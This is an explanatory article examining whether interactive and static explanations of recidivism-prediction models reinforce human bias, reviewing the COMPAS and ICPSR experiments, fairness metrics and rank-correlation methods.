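# Do explanations of AI predictions reinforce human bias? Evidence from recidivism decisions

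## Recidivism prediction, model explanations and what it means to reinforce a bias

Recidivism prediction means estimating whether police will arrest a defendant or prisoner again or, in pretrial settings, whether a defendant will break the terms of release. Judges and other officials in the United States have long relied on their own judgement to make this estimate. Many now also see a prediction from a statistical model, and researchers have tried adding an explanation of the prediction, partly in the hope of helping people notice when the model is wrong. But by drawing attention to a defendant's race, sex or age, an explanation could also strengthen a bias the reader already had, or make a biased judgement seem justified.

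In an invented example, a court must decide whether to release a man before his trial. He is 24, Black, and charged with a drug offence. He has four prior arrests and two prior convictions, and he once failed to appear in court. A model predicts that he will violate the terms of release. Beside the prediction, a display colours each entry in his profile according to whether it pushed the model towards "will violate", as the missed court date and the drug charge did, or towards "will not violate". Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, showed crowdworkers profiles with the same seven fields and asked them to predict what each defendant would do. In some conditions, the crowdworkers also saw the model's prediction.

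### What goes into the model and what appears on the screen

Three of the seven fields are protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex and age for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Developers of risk tools commonly leave race and sex out of the model. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) left them out of a pretrial model they built for an experiment, but still showed both in the profiles because a judge would know them anyway. Liu and colleagues included race and sex in their model to see how people would use the information, and warned that a deployed system should not include them.

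Leaving race out of a model does not remove all information about race. A proxy is a feature that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute, and prior arrests are the standard example. For a second experiment, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tabulated 47,141 defendants whom courts had released before trial. At least one prior arrest appeared in the records of 68.4% of Black defendants and 57.0% of white defendants, and the average number of prior arrests was 4.3 for Black defendants and 3.1 for white defendants. A model that uses prior arrests therefore uses information correlated with race, and so does a person who looks only at the arrest record, even if that person believes race played no part.

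The colours on the screen show feature importance, a number or rank for how much an input matters. An input's importance to the model's prediction can differ from its importance to the true outcome. In a model without race, race has no importance for the prediction. Yet in the same table 33.1% of the Black defendants and 25.6% of the white defendants violated the terms of release, so race has some statistical association with the outcome. Someone who names race as an important feature could therefore be right about the data even though the model doesn't use race. Researchers who compare people's rankings with either kind of importance often use rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree on a scale from -1 to 1.

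A static explanation is a fixed display of coloured or ranked features. An interactive explanation lets the user change inputs and watch the prediction change. Liu and colleagues built a version that showed the real profile beside an editable "what-if" copy, with sliders for age, prior arrests and prior convictions, buttons for sex and for a past failure to appear, and menus for race and offence type. A table listed the weight of every feature. A counterfactual explanation describes which changes to a case would have reversed the model's prediction. For example, the model would have predicted "will not violate" if a particular man had never missed a court date. Users can find counterfactuals themselves with the what-if copy, but they have to think of the right change first. Liu and colleagues suggested that later systems might propose the changes automatically.

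The race menu in this design lets a user see with one click whether the model would have treated a white man with the same record differently, which is a fair way to catch a biased model. But it also encourages users to experiment with race and think about it. Liu and colleagues warned about reinforced bias because they found that people given interactive explanations named age (in one dataset) or race and sex (in the other) as important more often than people given static ones.

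### Who makes the decision

Courts use risk assessments at several points. Before trial, the tool estimates the chance that a defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date, and a judge decides whether to release the defendant and on what conditions. At sentencing, the tool estimates the chance of reoffending. A parole board faces a similar question when it considers releasing a prisoner early. The legal scholar Mayson points out in the *Yale Law Journal* that judges, prosecutors, police, and probation and parole officers judged dangerousness subjectively long before these tools existed. The relevant comparison is therefore between a person with the tool and a similar person without it.

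Courts are still adopting these tools. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, report that 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts had adopted the Public Safety Assessment by December 2025. This tool gives defendants two scores, each from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and the risk of new criminal activity, and adds a flag for violence. Severson and colleagues recommend it as one part of a decision that leaves the judge some discretion. The R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) similarly recommends requiring courts to use a validated assessment, but never as the sole basis for detention.

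Judges do exercise that discretion. Kentucky required risk assessments for all pretrial release decisions in 2011. Green and Chen recount that the tool recommended immediate release without a financial condition for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then drifted back down. We can therefore learn little about how a model affects defendants from its accuracy and fairness alone, without studying the people who use its output. Most experiments on explanations have studied crowdworkers instead of judges, which is cheaper and permits random assignment, but the results may not apply to judges in court.

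### The COMPAS and ICPSR data

Most of this research uses defendants from two American datasets. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk tool, but researchers also use the name for a file of defendants that the news organisation ProPublica published. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) used the file to argue that the tool was biased against Black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters built the file. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. To analyse error rates, they used the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up.

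Liu and colleagues used data on these 7,214 defendants and their outcomes, but not their COMPAS scores. They trained their own model on sex, age, race, prior crimes, the degree of the charge, and counts of juvenile felonies and misdemeanours. An experiment "on COMPAS" in this sense uses data on defendants from Broward County and need not involve the commercial product.

The other dataset is called ICPSR, after the archive that distributes it, the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research. It is the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *State Court Processing Statistics, 1990-2009* (2014), which covers felony cases filed in about 40 of the 75 most populous counties each May in even years from 1990 to 2006 and in 2009. Officials followed each case until it ended or for one year. The full dataset includes 151,461 defendants. Green and Chen kept the 47,141 who were adults, had complete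 records, were listed as Black or white, and had been released by a court. Liu and colleagues kept 40,551, partly because they protected privacy by showing only defendants whose features matched those of at least two others.

Restricting the data to released defendants is unavoidable, since nobody can observe whether a detained person would have come back to court. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about people judges thought too risky to release.

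The labels, which are the outcomes the models learn to predict, also need careful interpretation. In the COMPAS file, recidivism means a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a hearing. In the ICPSR data, a violation means an arrest before trial, a failure to appear in court, or both. Of the released defendants in Green and Chen's data, 15.0% were arrested again, 20.3% failed to appear, and 29.8% did at least one. About half of the violators missed court without a new arrest, so a participant who reads "will violate" as "will commit a crime" has misunderstood the question.

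Neither label records crime itself. The Connecticut Sentencing Commission's *Connecticut Pretrial Tool Assessment Report* (2020) notes that studies almost always measure pretrial reoffending by rearrest, and in New Mexico "new criminal activity" likewise means any new arrest or charge. Arrest data miss offences that the police never hear of and include people who did nothing wrong. If police watch one group more closely, its members will be arrested more often for the same conduct, and those arrests will appear in both their prior records and the outcome. A participant's predictions can therefore be accurate by these labels and still be unfair to people who behaved no worse than others.

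### Measuring a disparity

A disparity is a difference between groups in decisions or in error rates. The false positive rate is the error rate that matters most to someone wrongly held in jail. Among people who did not reoffend, it is the share whom the model or the judge had marked as likely to reoffend.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 20 | 20 |
| Not arrested again | 10 | 15 |
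| Flagged as high risk | 12 | 6 |
| Flagged and later arrested | 8 | 4 |
| Flagged but not arrested again | 4 | 2 |
| False positive rate | 4/10 = 40% | 2/15 = 13% |
| Share of flags that proved right | 8/12 = 67% | 4/6 = 67% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, since two in three flagged people are arrested again. Yet among people who are not arrested again, those in group A are three times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. This happens because more people in group A are arrested again, so the model flags more people in that group, and its false flags fall on a smaller number of people who are not arrested again.

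The real COMPAS scores show the same pattern. ProPublica counted medium and high scores as flags and found false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, while 63% of the flagged Black defendants and 59% of the flagged white defendants did reoffend. Both comparisons are correct, so a claim that a tool or an explanation made things "more unequal" means little without a stated measure. Severson and colleagues could not test for racial differences at all, because they lacked race and ethnicity data for 64.6% of their New Mexico sample.

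Researchers can apply the same calculation to people by replacing the model's flags with participants' predictions or judges' detention orders and comparing the groups again.

### Three claims inside "explanations reinforce bias"

The word "reinforce" implies that a bias already existed and grew. Suppose that participants who see only the profiles rate Black defendants 5 percentage points riskier than white defendants with otherwise identical records. If the gap is 8 points with an explanation, the explanation reinforced a bias. If it is still 5, the explanation did not change the bias, and if participants started at zero and ended at 3, the explanation created one. We cannot tell these cases apart without a measurement taken before participants see the explanation, or from a randomly assigned group that never sees one.

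Because an explanation normally comes with a prediction, the effects of the two also have to be separated. In *Disparate Interactions*, which tested scores without explanations, Green and Chen found that the score led participants to raise their estimates 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. If researchers compared participants who saw a score and an explanation with participants who saw neither, they could easily attribute an effect of the score to the explanation. Their second experiment is useful here because some participants saw only the profile, some saw the profile and the score, and some saw both with a list of the features that had raised or lowered the predicted risk.

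Even with those groups defined, "reinforcing a bias" can mean several things. One is that people attend more to a protected attribute. Researchers can measure this by asking participants which features mattered to them, tracking their gaze, or fitting weights to their decisions to see how much race or age contributes. Self-report is the easiest method and probably the weakest. In Liu and colleagues' pilot interviews, most participants avoided mentioning sensitive features such as race. In Green and Chen's second experiment, 4.4% of the pretrial participants said they had considered race and 2.2% said they had deliberately ignored it. Those who ignored race had also noticed it, so more attention to race does not by itself count as more bias.

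The phrase may instead mean that people's decisions become more unequal. Here the evidence has to come from what they decide about comparable defendants in different groups. One of Green and Chen's measures works as follows. Let *c* be the average risk estimate for a defendant from people who saw no score, *t* the average from people who saw it, and *r* the score itself. The influence of the score is then

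(*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*).

If the estimates average 30% without the score and 40% with it, and the score is 50%, the influence is 10/20, or one half. A consistent difference in this number between Black and white defendants means that people respond to the same kind of advice differently depending on the defendant's race. The measure needs a group without a score because only that group provides the baseline, *c*. A person's own bias also differs from overreliance, which is following an AI prediction when it is wrong. Someone who simply copies a biased model will make unequal decisions without adding any prejudice of their own.

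Most of the experiments, however, ask participants to predict risk, while a judge must also decide whether to detain the defendant. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) separates the estimate of risk from the choice to detain, which must also weigh the defendant's liberty. In its experiment with 2,140 laypeople, a risk assessment improved participants' estimates but also made them more sensitive to increases in risk when deciding whether to detain, and the racial disparity in detention rose by 1.9%. Better or even fairer predictions are therefore not enough to show that decisions improved.

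Finally, the phrase may refer to legitimation, which means making a judgement appear justified, to the decider or to others, whether or not it is. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) objects that such tools give weak guesses "a veneer of scientific objectivity". An explanation could strengthen that impression. A judge who would have detained the man in the invented case anyway can now point to a coloured list that highlights his missed court date and drug charge, and the order seems better reasoned although nothing about it has changed. Neither attention data nor detention rates would show this effect. To detect it, researchers would have to hold the decision fixed, vary only the explanation, and ask deciders how confident they are, or ask defendants, lawyers and reviewing judges how justified the decision seems. They would also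 need independent grounds for calling the decision biased, since an explanation is supposed to make a sound judgement look sound.

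## The 2021 experiment in which people given interactive explanations named age and race more often

The warning that interactive explanations may reinforce bias comes from an experiment designed to study why a person working with an AI model so rarely predicts better than the model alone. Liu and colleagues suspected two causes. Researchers usually test people on cases that resemble the model's training data, where the model performs best and a person has little to add. Most earlier experiments also used static explanations, which don't let the user ask further questions. Liu and colleagues therefore tested people on cases that differed from the training data as well as cases that resembled it, and compared static explanations with an interactive one they built.

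The interactive explanations did not make people more accurate. To find out why, the researchers examined answers to an exit-survey question about which features had mattered to participants. The finding about age, race and sex came from this exploratory analysis. The result about bias is hard to interpret in large part because the researchers designed the experiment to measure accuracy.

### The model and the defendants

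For each recidivism dataset, Liu and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine. The model gives every feature value a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a defendant, and predicts a violation if the total passes a threshold. Its features included race and sex. Liu and colleagues chose a linear model partly because it is easier to explain than a deep neural network.

The weights are the same for every defendant, but changing race can flip one defendant's prediction and not another's. Suppose one man's weights add up to 0.2, just over a threshold of zero. Changing his race in the what-if copy subtracts 0.3, which flips the prediction. For a man with a total of 1.5, the same change leaves 1.2, so the prediction does not change. A user who tries the race menu on a few defendants could conclude that race decides everything or that it hardly matters, depending on which profiles they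 saw.

The researchers trained the models only on older defendants, those aged 25 or over in the ICPSR data and 26 or over in the COMPAS data. They tested each participant on 10 older and 10 younger defendants, drawn at random from pools of 180 each. The younger defendants represented cases unlike the training data, which a model may be given once a court starts using it. The researchers also considered splitting the ICPSR data by sex, but that changed the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, and they wanted a clear drop in accuracy.

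Both the models and people without AI help were less accurate on younger defendants than on older ones. Half of the defendants in the test pools had violated or reoffended, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On ICPSR defendants, the model's accuracy fell from 68.4% for older defendants to 55.0% for younger ones, and unaided people's fell from 60.9% to 55.9%. On COMPAS defendants, the model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 56.1%, and unaided people's from 60.0% to 54.5%. Younger defendants made up half of the test, so the model whose explanations participants had studied was only slightly better than guessing on that half.

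The design also made age conspicuous, because half the defendants each participant judged were in their late teens or early twenties. Age is one of the features most closely associated with reoffending in COMPAS, but the researchers balanced the outcomes within each age band, so young defendants in the test were about as likely to have reoffended as old ones. Relying on age would therefore have given participants almost no help in predicting who reoffended.

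### What participants saw

Participants with AI help began with six representative defendants. They predicted each outcome and then learned what had happened. The static display gave the model's prediction and coloured all seven fields, but showed no numbers. The interactive display added the what-if copy and the table of weights.

A quiz followed each of these training examples. Participants had to pick a feature that counted towards the model's prediction and then one that counted against it, choosing from two candidates each time. They could not continue until both answers were right. The program drew the correct answers at random from the features on the screen, so they could include race, sex or age. In a sample item from the ICPSR version, the right answers were a past failure to appear (towards) and "Race Black" (against). Since that model treated a missed court date as a sign of a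 violation, being Black must have lowered the predicted risk.

Everyone with AI help took the quiz, so the quiz alone cannot explain a difference between the static and interactive groups. But both groups learned from it that race was an acceptable answer to a question about what matters, shortly before they answered a similar question in the exit survey.

A pilot study by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of how people used the displays. Fifteen people recruited through university mailing lists thought aloud over Zoom while they judged ICPSR defendants and, in a second task, guessed people's professions from short biographies. When judging defendants, most participants focused on a few features: past failures to appear, prior arrests, prior convictions and the type of offence.

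Participants tended to reject a prediction when its explanation went against their intuition. One considered a drug offence too minor to point to a violation. Another could not see why the model treated a violent charge as a sign that the defendant would comply. The researchers guessed that people facing serious charges behave more carefully because they have more to lose. Participants' existing beliefs, at least those about offences, affected what they took from an explanation.

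Participants either didn't use the what-if copy until prompted or played with it at length. One of them said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." For the main experiment, the researchers therefore added a demonstration video and a counter showing how many defendants the participant had used the interactive features on.

### The six conditions

Liu and colleagues ran the main experiment with workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each dataset, they recruited 1,296 people and randomly assigned 216 to each of six conditions. Each condition paired one kind of help during training with one kind during the 20 test predictions.

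| Condition | Help in training | Help during the 20 predictions | Group in the exit-survey analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None/None | None | None | Left out |
| Static/None | Static | None | Static |
| Static/Static | Static | Static | Static |
| Interactive/None | Interactive | None | Interactive |
| Interactive/Static | Interactive | Static | Interactive |
| Interactive/Interactive | Interactive | Interactive | Interactive |

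The researchers set no time limit. Participants in the interactive conditions typically took 12 minutes and the others 7.

### Accuracy, overreliance and perceived usefulness

In recidivism prediction, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, which Liu and colleagues measured against the model's accuracy on the same defendants. In the ICPSR data, the p-value was 0.432 for older defendants and 0.184 for younger ones. In the COMPAS data, it was 0.274 and 0.430. No pair of conditions differed significantly, so there is no evidence that people predicted better with the AI's help than without it. When people guessed professions instead, seeing the model's predictions during the test did help, but interactive explanations helped no more than static ones.

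The researchers had also hoped that interactive explanations would make people more critical of wrong predictions, but they found no such effect. Overreliance was generally higher when participants could see the model's predictions during the test, whichever type of explanation came with them. In the ICPSR task, it was highest among people given interactive explanations throughout, though not significantly higher than among those given static ones throughout.

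In both recidivism datasets, people with interactive help throughout were significantly more likely than people with static help throughout to say the help they had during the test was useful. In COMPAS, they were also more likely to say the training was useful. Yet the interactive help had not measurably improved their accuracy.

### The features people named

In the exit survey, participants answered the question "What are the top three important features for you in this task?" by choosing from drop-down lists. Liu and colleagues compared how often the 432 people in the static group and the 648 in the interactive group chose each feature. They used the three features with the strongest rank correlation with the true outcomes as a benchmark.

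| Dataset | Named more often with interaction | Named less often with interaction | Three features most correlated with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Age, offence type | Prior convictions | Prior failure to appear, prior arrests, prior convictions |
| COMPAS | Race, sex | Charge degree | Prior crimes, age, race |

Only these differences remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In ICPSR, all three had p-values below 0.01. In COMPAS, the p-value was below 0.001 for race and below 0.05 for sex and charge degree. With groups of this size, an effect does not have to be large to produce a low p-value. For example, if about a quarter of people named race, a gap of roughly ten percentage points between the groups would be enough for a p-value below 0.001.

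In their introduction, the researchers describe interactive participants as more likely to "fixate on demographic features such as age and race". These participants named age significantly more often in ICPSR and race significantly more often in COMPAS, but neither dataset showed both effects. The phrase "age and race" therefore combines two separate results, which involved different defendants, outcomes and models. Of the six comparisons that involved a demographic feature (age, race and sex in each of two datasets), three were significant. Interactive participants also named offence type, which is not demographic, more often in ICPSR.

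The question's format also matters. Each participant picked three features, so one feature could gain picks only if another lost them. When more ICPSR participants picked age and offence type, fewer picks remained for the criminal record, and prior convictions were picked less often. The reduced attention to predictive features therefore follows largely from the increased attention to demographic ones, although the paper presents them as separate effects.

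### What the comparison can isolate

The analysis compares interactive explanations with static ones and leaves out the people who had no AI. Suppose that 20% of the static group and 30% of the interactive group named race. If 20% of the people without AI also named it, interactive explanations raised the figure. If 30% did, interactive explanations left the figure unchanged and static ones lowered it, perhaps by directing attention to prior crimes. If 40% did, both lowered it, and static ones lowered it more. The first case is the only one in which we could say that interactive explanations reinforced anything. The answers of the 216 people in None/None would help to distinguish these cases.

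The groups also differed in ways other than interaction. The interactive display included the table of numerical weights, which Liu and colleagues left out of the static display, and its users saw a demonstration of the what-if copy and spent longer on the task. A static table of weights might have had the same effect on the survey answers. If so, the sliders and menus did not cause the effect, and removing them would not prevent bias.

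Pooling the conditions creates another imbalance, since two thirds of the interactive group had the model's help during the test, compared with half of the static group. This probably explains little of the gap in how often the two groups named race. The shares differ by one sixth, so for help during the test to account for the whole gap, it would have to change how often people name race by six times that gap.

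The type of control doesn't explain the pattern either. In ICPSR, age, prior arrests and prior convictions all had sliders, but only age was named significantly more often. Race and offence type both had menus, but only offence type was named more often.

### When race is a right answer

Race and age are both among the three most important features in COMPAS on the reference list that Liu and colleagues chose. Three shifts in that dataset were significant. Participants given interactive explanations named race more often and charge degree less often, which brought their answers closer to the list, but they also named sex more often, which moved their answers further from it. The researchers concede in a footnote that the attention to race "might be justified to a certain extent". They conclude that interactive participants were less likely to identify the important features, which fits the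 ICPSR results well but the COMPAS results poorly.

Naming race could still be harmful even if the COMPAS participants who did so were right about the data. The COMPAS outcome is a new arrest, not crime itself, so a person who applies its association with race to individual defendants may predict the label better but treat people less fairly. This is a reason for concern, but it has to rest on an argument about fairness, because the comparison with the reference list counts attention to race as a success.

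### Reinforced bias or learned from the model

Liu and colleagues did not measure participants' beliefs before training, so the survey answers may reflect something other than reinforced bias. Participants may have explored the model, noticed which fields changed its predictions, and then reported what they had learned. The model included race, sex and age, and the training quiz had tested people on how it used its features. The survey's phrase "for you in this task" also does not clearly separate the participant's own reasons from the features that drove the model's predictions.

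If people are learning from the model, their answers should follow its weights, so interactive explanations of a model that ignores race should make them name race less often. If using a race menu brings out a prejudice, they should name race more often, however much weight the model gives it.

The results from the two datasets are weak evidence for learning. Both interfaces had a race menu, but participants named race significantly more often only in COMPAS, where race is also one of the strongest correlates of the outcome. However, COMPAS participants were predicting reoffending, while ICPSR participants were predicting violations that included missed court dates, so a prejudice about crime might affect only the first task. A more direct check would compare people's answers with the weights in the table they had seen. The researchers instead compared the answers with each feature's correlation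 with the true outcome, which is sensible for studying accuracy but cannot show where the answers came from.

Interaction might also have made people more willing to admit that they considered race. Most of the pilot participants avoided talking about race with an interviewer. After spending several minutes changing defendants' race at the researchers' invitation, people may feel freer to select it from a list, even if it played no greater part in their predictions.

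Two later experiments included the measurements needed to separate learning from reinforcement, although they used static explanations and were in other fields. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) first asked 607 laypeople to decide whether to invest money with borrowers described by ten personal traits. Participants made 10 decisions alone, then 20 with a model's predictions, and then judged the first 10 borrowers again without help. During the 20 decisions with predictions, one group saw only the predictions, and the other also saw how much each trait had contributed to the prediction.

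Predictions alone caused no significant lasting change in how people weighed the traits, but explanations did. The model counted competitiveness heavily against a borrower, and people had also counted it against borrowers from the start. Among people who had seen explanations, the weight given to competitiveness was still up by 148.6% in the last stage, after the explanations had been removed. These people had originally relied most on agreeableness, which had little effect on the model's predictions. They relied on it less while the explanations were on the screen, but returned to their earlier reliance on it afterward. In the last stage, they made the more profitable choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for people who had seen only predictions.

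The borrower's gender was among the ten traits, but at the outset it had significantly influenced decisions in only one of the two groups, so Bauer and colleagues drew no conclusion about it. The experiment shows how explanations affect beliefs about personality, but does not settle their effect on beliefs about a protected attribute.

Their second experiment measured beliefs directly. It asked 153 property professionals how many euros per square metre an apartment's city, a balcony, and the local share of Green voters added to or took off the listing price, both before and after they worked with a model. The researchers treated the later belief as a weighted average:

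later belief = *a* × earlier belief + (1 − *a*) × explanation.

If an expert thinks that a balcony adds €200, the explanation puts it at €600, and *a* is 0.75, the expert ends up at €300. Seeing explanations raised the pull towards the model's figure by about 25 percentage points, compared with seeing no help or only predictions. The pull was about 50% stronger when the explanation pointed in the same direction as the expert's earlier belief. For beliefs that experts held with high confidence, the estimated weight on the explanation was 0.15 when it contradicted them and 0.45 when it agreed with them. For beliefs they held less confidently, agreement made no significant difference.

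If recidivism works the same way, both readings of the 2021 result could be partly right. People would learn from the model that race mattered to its predictions, and those who already believed it would learn this most readily. Even a faultless explanation can strengthen a prejudice in this way. But the size of the effect depends on how many participants already held the belief and how firmly, and the COMPAS and ICPSR results don't include those numbers.

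### From naming race to using it

Liu and colleagues collected nearly 26,000 predictions for each dataset, all about defendants whose race was shown on screen. They reported how accurate the predictions were and how often people agreed with the model, but did not compare predictions for Black and white defendants. We therefore don't know whether people with interactive explanations judged Black defendants more or less harshly than other participants did.

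The survey answers cannot fill this gap, because they list which features participants considered important but not whether each feature made them more or less likely to predict a violation. In the sample quiz item from ICPSR, being Black made a prediction of a violation less likely. A participant who learned this and acted on it would name race as important and become more lenient towards Black defendants. Another participant might name race because they had noticed its influence and tried to correct for it.

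Researchers can measure how race affects predictions by varying what people see. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) changed how crowdworkers learned a defendant's race when predicting reoffending. In one experiment, some trials showed photographs and race labels, while others showed an "Image Unavailable" icon and gave no race. Crowdworkers predicted less reoffending in the trials with the icon. Varying race information in this way while showing people static or interactive explanations would test whether the 2021 warning applies to their decisions.

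*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) gives another reason not to assume that people used the features they named. It examined the reasons people gave when judging whether recidivism tools had treated pairs of defendants fairly. Many participants who mentioned race or sex did so to say that it should not matter. One wrote that "the sex of the individual should not warrant such a drastic difference". By contrast, of the 66 reasons that mentioned age, 62.1% came from people who let age influence them and found the treatment fair. This suggests that the ICPSR participants who named age are more likely to have used it than the COMPAS participants who named race or sex, although judging a tool's fairness is a different task from predicting what a defendant will do.

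Liu and colleagues proposed that people with interactive explanations make more mistakes when they overrule the model. ICPSR participants who had interactive help during the test overruled the model less often than those who had it only in training. They were wrong more often when they overruled it, but this difference was not significant. Both groups had trained with interactive explanations, so the comparison mainly concerns help during the test, and we can learn little from it about how interactive explanations compare with static ones. In the introduction, Liu and colleagues still cite the extra mistakes as part of their case that interactive explanations might reinforce bias, without saying that the difference was not significant.

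Elsewhere the researchers are more careful, calling the observation about bias "preliminary" and asking for further work on it. They say future research would have to justify using interactive explanations to support real decisions. They also acknowledge that crowdworkers lack judges' relevant experience, that the students in the pilot were no more representative, and that the younger defendants were harder for both people and the model. Their warning is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is a change in what people named on a survey, when the model used race and the training rewarded people for noticing that.

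### Later tests of interactive explanations

Nobody seems to have repeated the exit-survey comparison with recidivism cases. Later research on interactive explanations has mostly measured other outcomes. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of 48 user studies, found that interactive explanations generally improve perceived usefulness and the performance of people working with AI, but take more time. The 2021 experiment also found higher ratings and longer sessions, but no gain in accuracy. The reviewed studies conflict on whether interactive explanations affect overconfidence.

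Two newer experiments had less favourable results for interactive explanations. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), 18 machine-learning experts judged whether an image classifier's predictions were correct. Some could redirect the model's attention to other parts of the image and watch the prediction change, which they did about twice per image on average. They were right 73.57% of the time, compared with 72.68% with a static explanation. The sample was small, but the participants knew how such models work, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the lack of a clear benefit.

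*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) studied a task closer to recidivism decisions, in which 306 people decided whether to approve loans based on applicants' profiles. Some could question a conversational assistant about the model, and others used a dashboard of explanations. The assistant improved understanding and trust only slightly more than the dashboard did, and its users showed clear signs of overreliance. This is a reason to doubt that letting people ask questions will make them more critical of a model. The experiment did not test whether the conversations changed how much weight people gave to an applicant's age or sex.

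## Comparing what people and models treat as important with rank correlation

Researchers often use rank correlation to compare how people and models rank features by importance. It reduces the whole ordering to one number, so it cannot show which features changed rank. It is therefore a poor test of whether people's answers follow a model's weights or reflect their own prejudice, unless researchers also report how the ranks of race, sex and age changed.

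### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho starts from the rank of each feature in two orderings. For each feature, subtract one rank from the other to get the difference *d*, square it, and add up the squares. With *n* features and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The correlation is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed orderings, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Because the differences in rank are squared, one large move counts for more than several small moves that add up to the same distance. A feature that moves four places adds 16 to the sum, while four features that move one place each add 4 in total.

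Kendall's tau counts pairs instead. Take any two features and check whether both orderings put the same one higher. If *C* pairs agree and *D* pairs disagree,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

With seven features, tau is calculated from 21 pairs. Tau is usually closer to zero than rho on the same data, so a tau from one experiment should not be compared with a rho from another.

In the following invented example, a model and three groups of people rank the seven fields of the ICPSR profiles.

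| Invented example | Model | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior failure to appear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Prior arrests | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prior convictions | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Age | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Offence type | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Race | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Sex | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Σ*d*² | | 4 | 34 | 34 |
| Rho with the model | | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Tau with the model | | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

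Group B moves race up from sixth in the model's ranking to second, and moves prior arrests down to sixth. The squared differences add up to 34, so rho is 1 − 204/336, or 0.39. Group C ranks offence type first and prior failure to appear fifth, but keeps age, race and sex where the model has them. Its squared differences also add up to 34, so its rho is the same. Tau is also the same for both groups, because each orders 8 of the 21 pairs differently from the model. A researcher who reported only these coefficients would therefore describe groups B and C identically.

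With seven features, rho must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, and only group A's does. The test measures how often randomly shuffled ranks would match the model's ranking at least this well. Because the sample size is the number of features, recruiting another thousand people would not lower the threshold for a group's pooled ranking. The test also does not show whether two groups differ from each other. To test that, researchers can calculate rho separately for each participant and compare the groups' averages, which makes the number of people the sample size.

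### Ties and top-three answers

When features tie, each gets the average of the places they occupy together. The short formula for rho is then slightly wrong, and researchers should calculate the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. For Kendall's measure they can use a version called tau-b, which takes tied pairs out of the denominator:

τ_b = (*C* − *D*) / √((*N* − *T*₁)(*N* − *T*₂)).

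Here *N* is the number of pairs, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ordering.

A survey that asks for the top three features produces many ties. If the order of the picks doesn't matter, the three picks share rank 2 and the other four features share rank 5.5. Even a participant who picks exactly the model's top three scores only 0.87 on rho and 0.76 on tau-b, because the model's ranking has no ties.

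Rho also distinguishes less finely between participants when each picks three of the seven features without ordering them, because it then depends only on the sum of the model's ranks for those picks. In the invented example, one participant names prior failure to appear, prior arrests and race, which the model ranks 1, 2 and 6, for a sum of 9. Prior failure to appear, prior convictions and offence type (1, 3 and 5) also add up to 9, as do prior arrests, prior convictions and age (2, 3 and 4). Participants making these three selections all score 0.43, although the first named race, the second named no protected attribute and the third named age.

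Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?*, similarly object that studies in which people mark the words of a sentence as important or unimportant cannot show which of the important words matter more. Researchers can get an ordering for a whole group by ranking features by the share of participants who named each one, but the ranking discards the sizes of the shares. For example, if the features ranked just below and just above race were named by 10% and 31% of participants, race could rise from 12% to 30% without changing rank.

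The 2021 experiment avoided this problem because Liu and colleagues never correlated people's rankings with the model's. They calculated Spearman's coefficient between each feature and the true outcome across defendants. The coefficient for prior arrests, for example, is high if defendants with more arrests violated more often. They then compared participants' answers one feature at a time. In ICPSR, both groups mostly named the features at the top of the researchers' list. A rank correlation between people and the list would probably have been fairly high in both groups, and could easily have hidden the increase in participants who named age.

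### Which ordering to compare people with

One possible reference is each feature's correlation with the outcome, as in the 2021 experiment. Each correlation is calculated separately, so the one for race reflects any information race shares with prior arrests. For a feature like offence type, whose categories have no natural order, the correlation also depends on how researchers turn the categories into numbers.

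Another way to rank the features is by the model's weights. A weight in a linear model describes the effect of a feature with the others held fixed, so race can correlate with the outcome and still have a weight near zero once the model also uses prior arrests. The weights need a common scale before ranking, because a weight per year of age and a weight for a yes-or-no field are in different units. A common solution is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its feature.

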